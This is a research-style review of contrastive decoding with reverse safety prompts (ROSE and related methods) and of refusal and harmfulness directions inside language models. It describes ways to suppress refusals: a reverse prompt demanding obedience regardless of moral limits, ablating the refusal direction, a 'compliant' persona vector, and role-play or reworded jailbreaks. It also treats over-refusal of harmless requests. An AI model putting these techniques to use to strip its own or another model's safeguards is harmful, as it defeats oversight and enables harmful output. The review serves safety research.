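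The positive prompt is Llama 2's standard prompt, which describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and forbids harmful content. The reverse prompt describes a flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest assistant that may share false information. This assistant must also obey every command and answer every question, regardless of moral and legal limits. The two prompts therefore differ by design in whether the assistant can refuse, as well as in honesty, respect and helpfulness.

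### From toxic models to toxic prompts

Researchers were subtracting a fine-tuned model's bad predictions before they tried using a prompt to produce them. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. They subtracted the toxic model's logits from the non-toxic model's and added twice the difference to the logits of ordinary GPT-2. Both sets of comments came from the same source, so the general style of online comments could cancel out, which made the contrast more effective.

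They also tested a version in which ordinary GPT-2 replaced the non-toxic copy. When ordinary GPT-2 continued each harmless opening 25 times, it wrote something toxic at least once for 52% of the openings. Subtracting the toxic copy alone reduced this to 19%. The matched pair reduced it to 13% and wrote more fluent, less repetitive text than subtraction alone. Matching mattered far more when the goal was positive sentiment. From neutral openings, the matched pair wrote positive text 94% of the time, compared with 61% without the positive copy and 50% for ordinary GPT-2.

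In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, reasoning that small models have the same faults, such as repetition, but worse. They found that the raw difference can favor absurd tokens. In a passage where "1961" was a sensible next word, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8\times10^{-14}$ under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is almost 40,000, the highest of any token. The method therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top choice.

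With *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) replaced the second model with a prompt. They ran one model with and without a prefix that described the following text as threatening, profane or full of negative stereotypes, and pushed its predictions away from the tokens the prefix made more likely. On 1,000 highly toxic openings, the average toxicity score of the continuations fell from 0.375 to 0.299. Telling the model *not* to write such text instead raised the score to 0.441. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably explains why describing such text and subtracting the description's effect worked better than forbidding it.

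The same arithmetic also came from image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. With a positive prompt $c$ and a negative prompt $\bar c$, the new log-probability of a token $w$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log P(w\mid \bar c)+\gamma\big(\log P(w\mid c)-\log P(w\mid \bar c)\big).$$

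Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary decoding from the positive prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two prompts' predictions. The chatbot test used two closely matched prompts. The negative prompt was the default system prompt, which asks for an appropriate response, and the positive prompt asked instead for, say, a sad response. At $\gamma=3$, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better 75% of the time, while its relevance to the user's question was about the same.

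If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change its choice. Guidance of strength $\gamma$ therefore produces the same tokens as ROSE with $a=1-1/\gamma$. The best chatbot setting corresponds to $a\approx0.67$, and the *PREADD* toxicity experiment to $a=0.5$. Zhong and colleagues used $a=0.5$ for free-form answers and $a=0.7$ for multiple choice. ROSE thus took most of its formula from earlier work and added a written opposite of the safety prompt.

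### What the factor *a* does

The rule looks as if it takes the safe prompt's prediction and makes a correction to it. Rewriting it shows how large the correction is:

$$z^+-a\,z^-=(1-a)\,z^+ + a\,(z^+-z^-).$$

At $a=0.5$, the difference between the two prompts' logits has the same weight as the positive logits. At $a=0.7$ it has 2.3 times their weight, and at $a=0.9$ nine times. At $a=1.1$ the positive logits have a weight of $-0.1$, so a token that is equally likely under both prompts, such as the second half of a half-written word, scores lower the more likely it is.

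This fits what Zhong and colleagues found when they varied $a$ from $-0.5$ to 1.1 on Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model's score on a test of responsible answers rose steadily until $a$ reached 0.7, but had fallen by the time $a$ reached 1.1. They attribute the decline to serious disturbance of the logits of normal tokens.

ROSE has no filter for implausible tokens, so it can favor an absurd one even when $a$ is below 1. For example, we can compare "NetMessage", using its earlier probabilities, with a sensible token that has a probability of one half on both sides. Using log-probabilities, which give the same ranking as logits, "NetMessage" scores $-4.5$ at $a=0.5$ and the sensible token scores $-0.3$. At $a=0.7$ the scores are 1.5 and $-0.2$, so "NetMessage" ranks higher. This is close to a worst case, because one model's predictions under two prompts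 should rarely differ as much as those of two models of very different sizes. Still, it suggests one reason why a smaller $a$ might suit free-form answers, where a single absurd token can derail the rest. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a plausibility filter to guidance with negative prompts, and reports that the filter performs well even though it departs from the method's probabilistic derivation.

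The difference $z^+-z^-$ equals $\log P_+/P_-$ up to a constant shared by all tokens. RLCD's preference model uses the same log-ratio, so ROSE has the same problem with confounds.

### Steering without a fixed direction

ROSE never alters an activation, yet its effect on the choice of token closely resembles steering at the last layer. A language model computes its logits by normalising the final activation and multiplying the result by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row per token. Write $g$ for the normalised activation, so that $z=Wg$. Then, for $a<1$,

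$$z^+-a\,z^-=(1-a)\,W\!\left[g^+ +\frac{a}{1-a}\,(g^+-g^-)\right].$$

The factor $1-a$ in front doesn't affect which token ranks highest. The bracketed expression is the steering formula $h+\alpha v$, with $v=g^+-g^-$ and a strength $\alpha$ of 1 at $a=0.5$ or 2.3 at $a=0.7$. Sanchez and colleagues draw the same connection for guidance, which they describe as a step through a vector space. They chose logits partly because logits are linear in the last hidden layer.

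However, contrastive activation addition uses one averaged vector as $v$ for every request, whereas ROSE recomputes it at every token from the current request and the answer so far. At the first token, $v$ might point from "First" towards "Sorry", and ten tokens later from "fuse" towards "illegal". Activations this close to the output mostly determine the next word, so these vectors may have little in common. ROSE could therefore work even in a model that has no general harmlessness direction.

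ROSE also provides little evidence about the difference's causal role. Only the matrix $W$ comes after the change, so a successful result doesn't show that later layers rely on the difference. One could look for a shared direction by recording $v$ for thousands of tokens, measuring the cosines between these vectors, and testing whether their average steers as well as the vectors recomputed at each token. Zhong and colleagues measured answers rather than activations, so we have to judge from behaviour whether ROSE's difference contains one coherent concept.

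### Nonsense about a juggler

ROSE made answers safer by its developers' measures. On a set of 1,960 harmful questions, the share of Alpaca-13B's answers that ChatGPT judged harmless rose from 60.3% to 74.3%. The reverse prompt on its own lowered that share to 26.4%, so the prompt could produce bad behaviour.

The more informative experiment, on Alpaca-7B, compared the usual reverse prompt with three alternatives. The first subtracted a run with no system prompt. The second used random words in the same sentence pattern as the positive prompt, describing a polka-dotted, pineapple-scented juggler who must avoid penguin-wrestling. The third replaced key words of the positive prompt with their opposites. The usual reverse prompt was a freer and more fluent rewriting than the third.

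The tests were CValues, with 1,712 multiple-choice questions on responsible behaviour, and SafetyBench, with 11,435 multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of safety in Chinese and English. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt subtracted | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, nothing subtracted | 68.80 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| No system prompt | 71.42 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
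| Juggler | 71.72 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 72.14 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Rewritten opposite | 72.49 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

On CValues, subtracting the juggler prompt's predictions raised the score by 2.92 points, 79% of the 3.69-point gain from subtracting the rewritten opposite prompt's. Subtracting a run with no system prompt gave 71% of that gain. Neither run's input included a system prompt about safety, harm or anything opposed to them. Like the opposite prompt, both lack the positive prompt's instructions, so subtracting any of the three amplifies those instructions. Most of the improvement on this test therefore doesn't depend on contrasting safety with its opposite.

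Some of the effect may not depend on the instructions. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the same subtraction rule before ROSE and found that it made a model less likely to give the same answer, such as "True", to question after question. A habitual preference for one option appears in both runs, so subtraction shrinks it. If Alpaca-7B tends to choose one letter, almost any second prompt could raise its accuracy on a multiple-choice test on any subject.

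On SafetyBench, by contrast, the content of the reverse prompt did matter, though the benefit was small. The juggler prompt left Chinese accuracy unchanged and lowered English accuracy by 0.6 points, while the rewritten opposite raised them by 1.2 and 0.5. Subtracting the run with no system prompt lowered accuracy much more, especially in English, where it fell by 5.1 points. That run differs from the positive run in everything that a long set of instructions changes, including some things that probably help the model answer questions. The juggler prompt is similar to the positive prompt in length and grammar, so more of those effects can cancel. In English, matching the positive prompt's form in this way recovered 4.5 points, and switching from the juggler to the rewritten opposite added another 1.1.

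Zhong and colleagues give no error bars, but the number of questions allows a rough check. On CValues, the rewritten opposite beat the juggler by 0.77 points, a net gain of 13 questions out of 1,712. Changing the prompt usually makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so by the usual 5% standard, a net gain of 13 is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 45 answers changed in total. The juggler's net gain of 50 questions over ordinary decoding would be distinguishable from chance even if 600 answers changed. CValues therefore provides quite strong evidence that a nonsense prompt helps, but only weak evidence that a real opposite helps more.

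On SafetyBench in English, by contrast, the rewritten opposite's lead over the nonsensical juggler prompt is about 126 questions, which would be statistically significant with up to about 4,100 changed answers. Its 0.5-point gain over ordinary decoding is about 57 questions, which could be significant only with fewer than about 850 changed answers. So the opposite very probably beat the juggler prompt, but it is less certain that it beat ordinary decoding. All these comparisons used one 7-billion-parameter model.

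Zhong and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the reverse prompt in eight ways. With Vicuna-7B, another small chat model, every version beat ordinary decoding on CValues, and the scores were close together. They conclude that the method is robust, which is true for practical purposes. But if a juggler prompt can produce most of the gain on that test, similar scores from eight paraphrases are no evidence that the model has one stable opposite of safety.

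### Empty and random prompts elsewhere

Other experiments with control prompts point the same way as the juggler result, though that result itself might be a quirk of Alpaca-7B. Kim and colleagues used negative prompts to help models follow instructions on unfamiliar language tasks. One of their negative prompts told the model to always do the opposite of what the user asked, and another replaced the instruction with a single random word. On 119 tasks, the random word increased four models' overlap with reference answers by 60% to 88% as much as the opposite instruction did. For another model, the two were practically tied. On a second set of tasks, the random word raised a model's score from 43.25 to 44.44, while the opposite instruction raised it only to 43.42.

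This is less surprising than the juggler, because Kim and colleagues were trying to strengthen the influence of an instruction, and removing the instruction is already a natural opposite of including it. For safety, by contrast, an empty prompt is very different from a malicious one.

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared those two directly, using free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Seven models answered 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks, and ChatGPT judged the answers. With a safe system prompt and ordinary decoding, 71.4% of the answers were harmless. Subtracting a run with an empty prompt raised the figure to 85.4%. Subtracting a run with a written opposite raised it to 84.4%, so on average the written opposite did no better than the empty prompt.

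They then replaced the written prompts with sequences of vectors, training one to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply. This optimised pair reached 92.4%. To see which prompt in the pair mattered, they tried different combinations on two models without safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers from the Llama 2 model.

| Positive prompt | Prompt subtracted | AdvBench | Malicious Instruct | HarmfulQA |
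|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised safe | Empty | 92 | 78 | 68 |
| Optimised safe | Written opposite | 91 | 84 | 89 |
| Optimised safe | Optimised harmful | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Empty | Optimised harmful | 18 | 19 | 15 |

The HarmfulQA column gives the strongest evidence that a real opposite helps. Replacing the empty prompt with a written one added 21 points, far too many to be chance with 100 requests. The same change made no difference on AdvBench, and the Llama 3 model scored at least 97% whichever of the three prompts was subtracted. How much an opposite contributes depends on the model, the benchmark and the positive prompt.

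The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the idea that the subtraction removes a concept of harm. If it did, subtracting from the unprompted model's predictions should leave fairly harmless answers. Fewer than a fifth were harmless, compared with 36 to 52% on these benchmarks for an ordinary safe prompt with no subtraction. The method needed a positive prompt that already encouraged refusal. *PREADD* reduced toxicity by subtracting from an unprompted model's predictions, but its task was to continue text, where leaving out an insult may be enough. Answering a harmful request safely usually requires the model to do something else, such as decline.

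### Damage, benefit and better answers to everything

Zhong and colleagues defend using an opposite prompt by pointing out that the more a reverse prompt lowers the CValues score when used alone, the more ROSE gains from subtracting it. They report a strong positive correlation, and Kim and colleagues had found the same pattern on their language tasks. The correlation is a sensible guide for choosing a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about concepts than it looks. If a test score changes roughly linearly with the logits, and moving from the positive prompt's logits towards the reverse prompt's lowers the score, then moving the same distance the other way must raise it by about as much. The correlation would therefore appear whether the reverse prompt lowers the score by making the answers malicious, confused or fixated on an irrelevant topic.

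ROSE also improved answers that had little to do with safety. On AlpacaEval, a set of 804 general instructions, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.27% to 43.23%, and Vicuna-7B's rose from 48.20% to 52.80%. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reverse prompt induces bad answers to ordinary requests too, so subtracting its predictions improves those answers. This is very plausible, since the reverse prompt describes an unhelpful and dishonest assistant, and it means the contrast isn't selective for safety.

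ROSE's gain on AlpacaEval could instead come from amplifying the prompt's effect in general. Sanchez and colleagues improved many small models on ordinary tasks by contrasting a prompt with its absence. At $\gamma=1.5$, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, though the prompts didn't mention helpfulness or harm. Running AlpacaEval with the juggler prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the published ablation covers only CValues and SafetyBench.

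### Safer answers or more refusals?

For harmful questions, ROSE's evaluation barely distinguished safety from refusal. In head-to-head comparisons, Zhong and colleagues told ChatGPT to assess how effectively each answer refused. One of their benchmarks, XSTest, has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look dangerous. With ROSE, Alpaca-7B's score on the unsafe requests rose from 76.5% to 88.0%. They report no results for the safe requests, which would have shown whether ROSE also made the model refuse those.

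Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, studied refusals of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They found that system prompts emphasising safety made models more sensitive to words like "kill", even in harmless questions. Their method, Self-CD, therefore reverses the contrast by subtracting the difference between predictions with and without a safety prompt. They report that this cut the refusal rate by an average of 20% with almost no effect on safety.

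*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Self-CD on three newer models, with less favourable results. In Llama 3, Self-CD reduced refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 32.6% to 19.9%, but it also reduced refusals of malicious requests from 99.3% to 91.5%. The other two models showed the same trade-off.

Qi and colleagues then compared two runs, one with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and one with no system prompt. They tried always adding the difference between their predictions, as ROSE does with its own contrast, always subtracting it, as Self-CD does, and switching between adding and subtracting. The table shows average refusal rates for the three models.

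| Use of the difference | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Switch between them | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Adding the difference raised both kinds of refusal, and subtracting it lowered both. The change for malicious requests looks small because the models already refused nearly all of them, but the share they didn't refuse grew from about 0.5% to 2.5%. A difference that represented harmfulness well should have widened the gap between the two refusal rates, but this one mainly changed how willing the models were to answer anything. That is unsurprising for a prompt that asks only for refusal, and Qi and colleagues didn't run ROSE itself. But ROSE's reverse prompt also tells the model to answer every question, so its difference very likely includes some of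 the same general willingness to answer.

They also tested how much safety wording mattered, by building the difference from prompts that gave safety a low, medium or high priority. On Qwen3-8B, the blunt request for refusal, which didn't mention safety, worked better than all three. With the switching method, it led the model to refuse the fewest harmless requests (7.9%, compared with 9.6% for the high-priority safety prompt) and the most malicious ones (99.7%, compared with 99.3%).

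The switching method distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones by how the model reacts to them without a system prompt. It uses the contrast between prompts only to push the model towards or away from refusing. At each token where it operates, the method checks whether the model without a system prompt has the same top choice as the model told to refuse, and is nearly as confident in it. If so, the method adds the refusal difference, and otherwise it subtracts it.

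## Harmful and harmless requests: one refusal direction or two separate concepts

ROSE and related methods change refusals by adjusting the scores of individual words. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single vector inside a chat model could also change refusals. This difference-in-means vector was the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, recorded after the model had read each request. Adding the vector made models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. Researchers usually call its direction the refusal direction.

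The opposite prompts here are harmful and harmless requests, with no instructions about how the model should behave. Safety training has already taught the model to respond to the two kinds of request differently.

The refusal direction looks like the best candidate so far for a single internal concept. Adding it and removing it have opposite effects, as one would expect if the model uses it, and it is unusually stable. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) took the direction from English prompts and found that it worked almost perfectly in other languages. Translation changes a request's vocabulary and grammar, so the direction can't depend much on either. But translation doesn't change which requests are harmful or, for the most part, which ones the model refuses, so this result can't show which of the two the direction represents.

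### One vector with two names

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the harmful set is also, more or less, the refused set. Suppose that harmfulness and refusal each have their own direction, $d_H$ and $d_R$, and that each request has either the full amount of a feature or none of it. Measured from the harmless requests that the model accepts, the average activations of the four possible groups would be:

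| | Model accepts | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | $0$ | $d_R$ |
| Harmful request | $d_H$ | $d_H+d_R$ |

The usual contrast subtracts the top left cell (harmless requests that the model accepts) from the bottom right one (harmful requests that it refuses), which gives $d_H+d_R$. Separating the two terms requires harmful requests that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. Both are rare because safety training is designed to eliminate them.

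Arditi and colleagues named the vector after refusal, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) at one point says the same subtraction gives a "harmfulness direction", which can then be used to control refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a vector of this kind both to score how harmful a request is and to change whether the model refuses it. The harmful and harmless requests also tend to be about unrelated subjects, as *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* notes, so the vector can capture differences in topic.

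### Two tokens, two groupings

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected requests for all four cells of the table. They used straightforward requests with no attempt to trick the model, so the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused were ordinary mistakes.

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The prompt is longer than the request because chat software wraps each request in formatting markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when the closing markers were missing, which suggested that refusals might form there. The model has read the whole request by the time it reaches either token, so any difference between the two reflects what the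 model does next with the same information.

At each token, the researchers measured whether the requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused lay closer to the harmful requests it refused or to the harmless ones it accepted.

| Kind of mistake | Closer group at the last token of the request | Closer group at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
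| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. Of the tokens they checked nearby, the last token of the request was the only one where refused harmless requests and accepted harmful requests both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

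The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an alternative explanation. A model might accept a harmful request because it misclassifies the request as harmless. Activations that encoded only whether the model classifies a request as harmful would then produce the right-hand column too. For this explanation to hold, the model would have to classify the same request correctly at one token and incorrectly a few tokens later, which seems unlikely but possible.

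Measurements at the last token of a request can also be confounded by which token it is, because some requests end in a question mark and others in a full stop or a noun. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how far requests lay along a harmfulness direction at this position, and in 71 of 75 training runs the identity of the final token explained the results. Even after correcting for each final token's average, the paper found that requests' positions along the direction were correlated across models trained on the same kind of data, with a mean correlation of 0.74. The last position therefore seems to hold more than punctuation, but a careful contrast should balance how the harmful and harmless requests end.

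Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means vector at each of the two tokens, calling the one at the end of the request the harmfulness direction and the one at the end of the prompt the refusal direction. Both vectors come from the same sets of harmful and harmless requests, as Chua, Wu and colleagues describe in *HARC* (2026), so the data are as confounded as before. The method relies on the model not having settled on a refusal by the end of the request.

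In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so an experimenter who only counted refusals would have concluded that both were refusal directions. Telling them apart required a test in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers.

### Asking the model about harm

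In the reply inversion test, the model reads a sentence such as "User wants to make a cake" and is asked whether this could cause harm. It must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual wording, so the correct answer sounds like a refusal when the request is harmless and like agreement when it is harmful. Two examples from slides by Zhao and colleagues show the pattern.

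| The user wants to make | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary harmless request makes the model refuse, but adding it to the question about a cake makes the model say "Certainly". Both effects could come from a vector that makes the request seem more harmful, but not from one that simply favours refusal words.

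The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", whereas a vector that made requests seem more harmful should have made "Certainly" more likely. Across the whole test, Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal direction usually left the model's answers about harmless requests unchanged.

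The test shows that the harmfulness direction isn't just a refusal direction, but it doesn't rule out every other confound. A vector for weapons, crime or danger in general might also turn "No" into "Certainly".

A reader of the forum version objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, because a real refusal would decline to answer the question. The reader argued that if the refusal direction produced "No" instead, this might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all. The researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers. They replied that the name describes what the direction does, which is mostly to make the model output refusal-like words, and that it would be interesting to study whether models have a higher-level concept of declining. When the reader asked what would happen without the instruction to say "Certainly" or "No", they answered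 that the model might decline to answer in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

The harmfulness and refusal directions still count as separate despite this objection, since they behaved differently on the same questions. But the objection weakens the idea that the refusal direction represents a decision. The researchers say it may be closer to a preference for words like "No" and "Sorry".

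### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models may also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is incomplete or answering it would require a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, unfinished questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

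These cosines near 0.5 are not evidence of a shared refusal component on their own, because ten of the 11 directions were differences from the same pool of benign requests. Suppose that the average activations for crime requests, unfinished questions and benign requests were equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle. The vectors from the benign average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if crime requests and unfinished questions had nothing in common.

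Steering provides better evidence. At the strengths chosen for Gemma 2, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The test set was built so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Because almost every answer at these strengths is a refusal, differences between the directions would be hard to detect, but Joad and colleagues found broadly similar trends at lower strengths. They describe the directions as a single control knob. Turning it up makes the model refuse harmless requests as readily as harmful ones, so it clearly does not control how well the model recognises harm.

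The directions did differ in how they made the model refuse. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while one from unfinished questions produced brief expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all the refusals, plus others specific to a style or subject. With the direction for harmful requests removed, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

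The vector from the ordinary contrast between harmful and normal requests also affects the style of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added this vector to Gemma 2 when it received requests about itself, such as one for its system prompt. The model still refused, but in the language of content safety. Safety-related words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors. So the vector includes some of the vocabulary of one kind of refusal along with the tendency to refuse.

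The phrasing of requests could also be a confound. In an informal forum post from 2026, one user tested this with 20 sets of four short texts. Each set had an instruction and a statement on a harmful topic, and an instruction and a statement on a neutral one. For example, one set contained "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the same sentence about a candle, and a factual statement about each. In all nine models, a text's position along the user's direction depended much more on whether it was an instruction than on whether it was harmful. The average effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.638 for instruction versus statement and 0.083 for harmful versus neutral.

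That result has limited bearing on the standard refusal direction. The user built the direction from pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from requests, and averaged activations over whole texts instead of reading them at the end of the prompt. A factual statement also asks for nothing, so the model has nothing to refuse. The user didn't test steering, and the forum's moderators rejected the post, partly for quality reasons. Still, including texts that aren't instructions is a sensible control, because a benchmark containing only instructions can't be used to tell whether a supposed harmfulness score measures how much a text sounds like an instruction.

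### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues specified what a refusal direction should do and searched for vectors that do it, instead of starting from a contrast between requests. Adding more of the vector should steadily increase refusals, and removing it should suppress refusals of harmful requests without changing the model's answers to harmless ones.

The search found vectors that performed about as well as the difference-in-means vector or better, with fewer side effects. One side effect was a lower score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Removing the difference-in-means vector from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new vector lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the new vectors reduced this drop by 40% on average. The difference-in-means vector evidently includes something that affects truthful answers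 but isn't needed to control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They searched for perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every combination

$$r=\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

controls refusal, as long as at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They call such a region a concept cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance declined as the number of dimensions grew, and it declined faster in smaller models.

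If two perpendicular vectors both control refusal, the refusal direction isn't unique, but the model may still have only one refusal mechanism. Suppose that mechanism responded to a single direction $s$. Five vectors perpendicular to each other could each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with $s$, and adding any of them would increase refusals. But removing one of them would take away only a fifth of a signal along $s$. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their cones by removing one sampled vector at a time, so their results are hard to explain with a single direction, though it could still explain them if losing part of the signal is enough to change the answer.

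To address this problem more directly, they next took a new refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, and found that removing either direction in early layers weakened the other in later layers. Because perpendicular directions could still affect each other, the researchers adopted a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

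They found several directions that approximately met this criterion and still controlled refusal. Removing more of them at once had a larger effect, but combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism controls refusal.

The search by Wollschläger and colleagues is weaker evidence about how many *concepts* of refusal a model has, because they trained every vector to produce the same target answers, which they had generated with the original difference-in-means direction. The vectors might therefore be different ways of producing one kind of refusal. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets may limit the search's ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

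### Does refusal depend on persona?

Refusal may also depend on the character the model is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, made a vector for a "compliant" persona by contrasting two sets of system prompts. When they added it to the model, the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The persona vector had a cosine of only $-0.18$ with the refusal direction in Llama and $-0.28$ in Qwen, so Zhong and Li argue that it doesn't simply cancel refusal. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal, but the persona prevents it from being expressed.

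The prompts used to build the vector make this conclusion doubtful. The positive prompts ask for complete and direct answers, while the negative ones tell the model to withhold information, and several explicitly order it to refuse. One negative prompt ends "Being unhelpful is your default state." A vector made from these prompts should reflect the difference between answering and refusing, whether or not it also reflects a persona. Its low cosine similarity with the standard refusal direction doesn't rule this out, since Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions that are perpendicular to one another.

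Zhong and Li classed 42% of steered Llama's answers to harmful requests as harmful and 56% as "degenerate", a category for answers that neither refuse nor do harm and are typically incoherent or off topic. Harmless requests still got coherent answers in all 50 test cases.

Zhong and Li's main evidence for a gate comes from adding the persona vector at layer 20 and then removing the persona direction at some layer. The table gives Llama's refusal rates.

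| Treatment | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Added at layer 20, direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Added at layer 20, direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Added at layer 20, direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Added at layer 20, direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Added at layer 20, a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

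The recovery to 96.8% looks impressive, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees it. If $\hat v$ is the persona direction with length 1, adding $\alpha\hat v$ to an activation $h$ and then removing everything along $\hat v$ gives

$$(h+\alpha\hat v)-\big((h+\alpha\hat v)\cdot\hat v\big)\hat v=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ cancels out, so the outcome is the same as if the researchers had never added the vector and had only removed the model's own component along it. That component evidently mattered little, because the refusal rate was within a percentage point of normal. The failure at layer 18 is also unsurprising, because removing a direction there can't undo an addition at layer 20.

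The rows for layers 22 and 24 show that later layers gradually turn the added vector into changes along other directions, until removing the original one undoes only about half of the effect. Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction alongside the persona vector. In Llama, adding it at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. This supports their claim that the persona vector interferes with refusal at a late stage. It doesn't show whether an ordinary persona does the same in an unsteered model. Persona prompts that never mention refusing or withholding would test that more fairly.

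### Where the two directions separate

The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate has held up well in several other models, but the degree of separation depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues measured both directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B and found them closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The same general structure appeared in five model families. By contrast, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change accompanying a refusal was almost perpendicular to a harmfulness direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. The two experiments use somewhat different definitions of refusal, which may explain part of the disagreement.

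Chua and colleagues also recorded activations while models were writing their answers, to avoid the original confound. For harmfulness, they subtracted the average activation during benign answers from the average during harmful answers, so neither set contained refusals. For refusal, they subtracted the average during harmful answers from the average during refusals of the same requests. At layer 27, each direction aligned with the direction for the same concept taken from the prompt and was nearly perpendicular to the other concept's direction. The method may produce part of the agreement for refusal, because the researchers obtained the harmful answers by suppressing the prompt's refusal direction. This could also affect the harmfulness result, but that contrast is still less confounded than the usual one.

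Attempts to trick models can separate the two concepts without any steering. Chua and colleagues found that requests framed as role-play left the harmfulness direction active but suppressed the refusal direction, while requests with reworded content did the reverse. Both kinds of attack succeeded in the cases they examined, so a model can answer a request even when its refusal direction is active.

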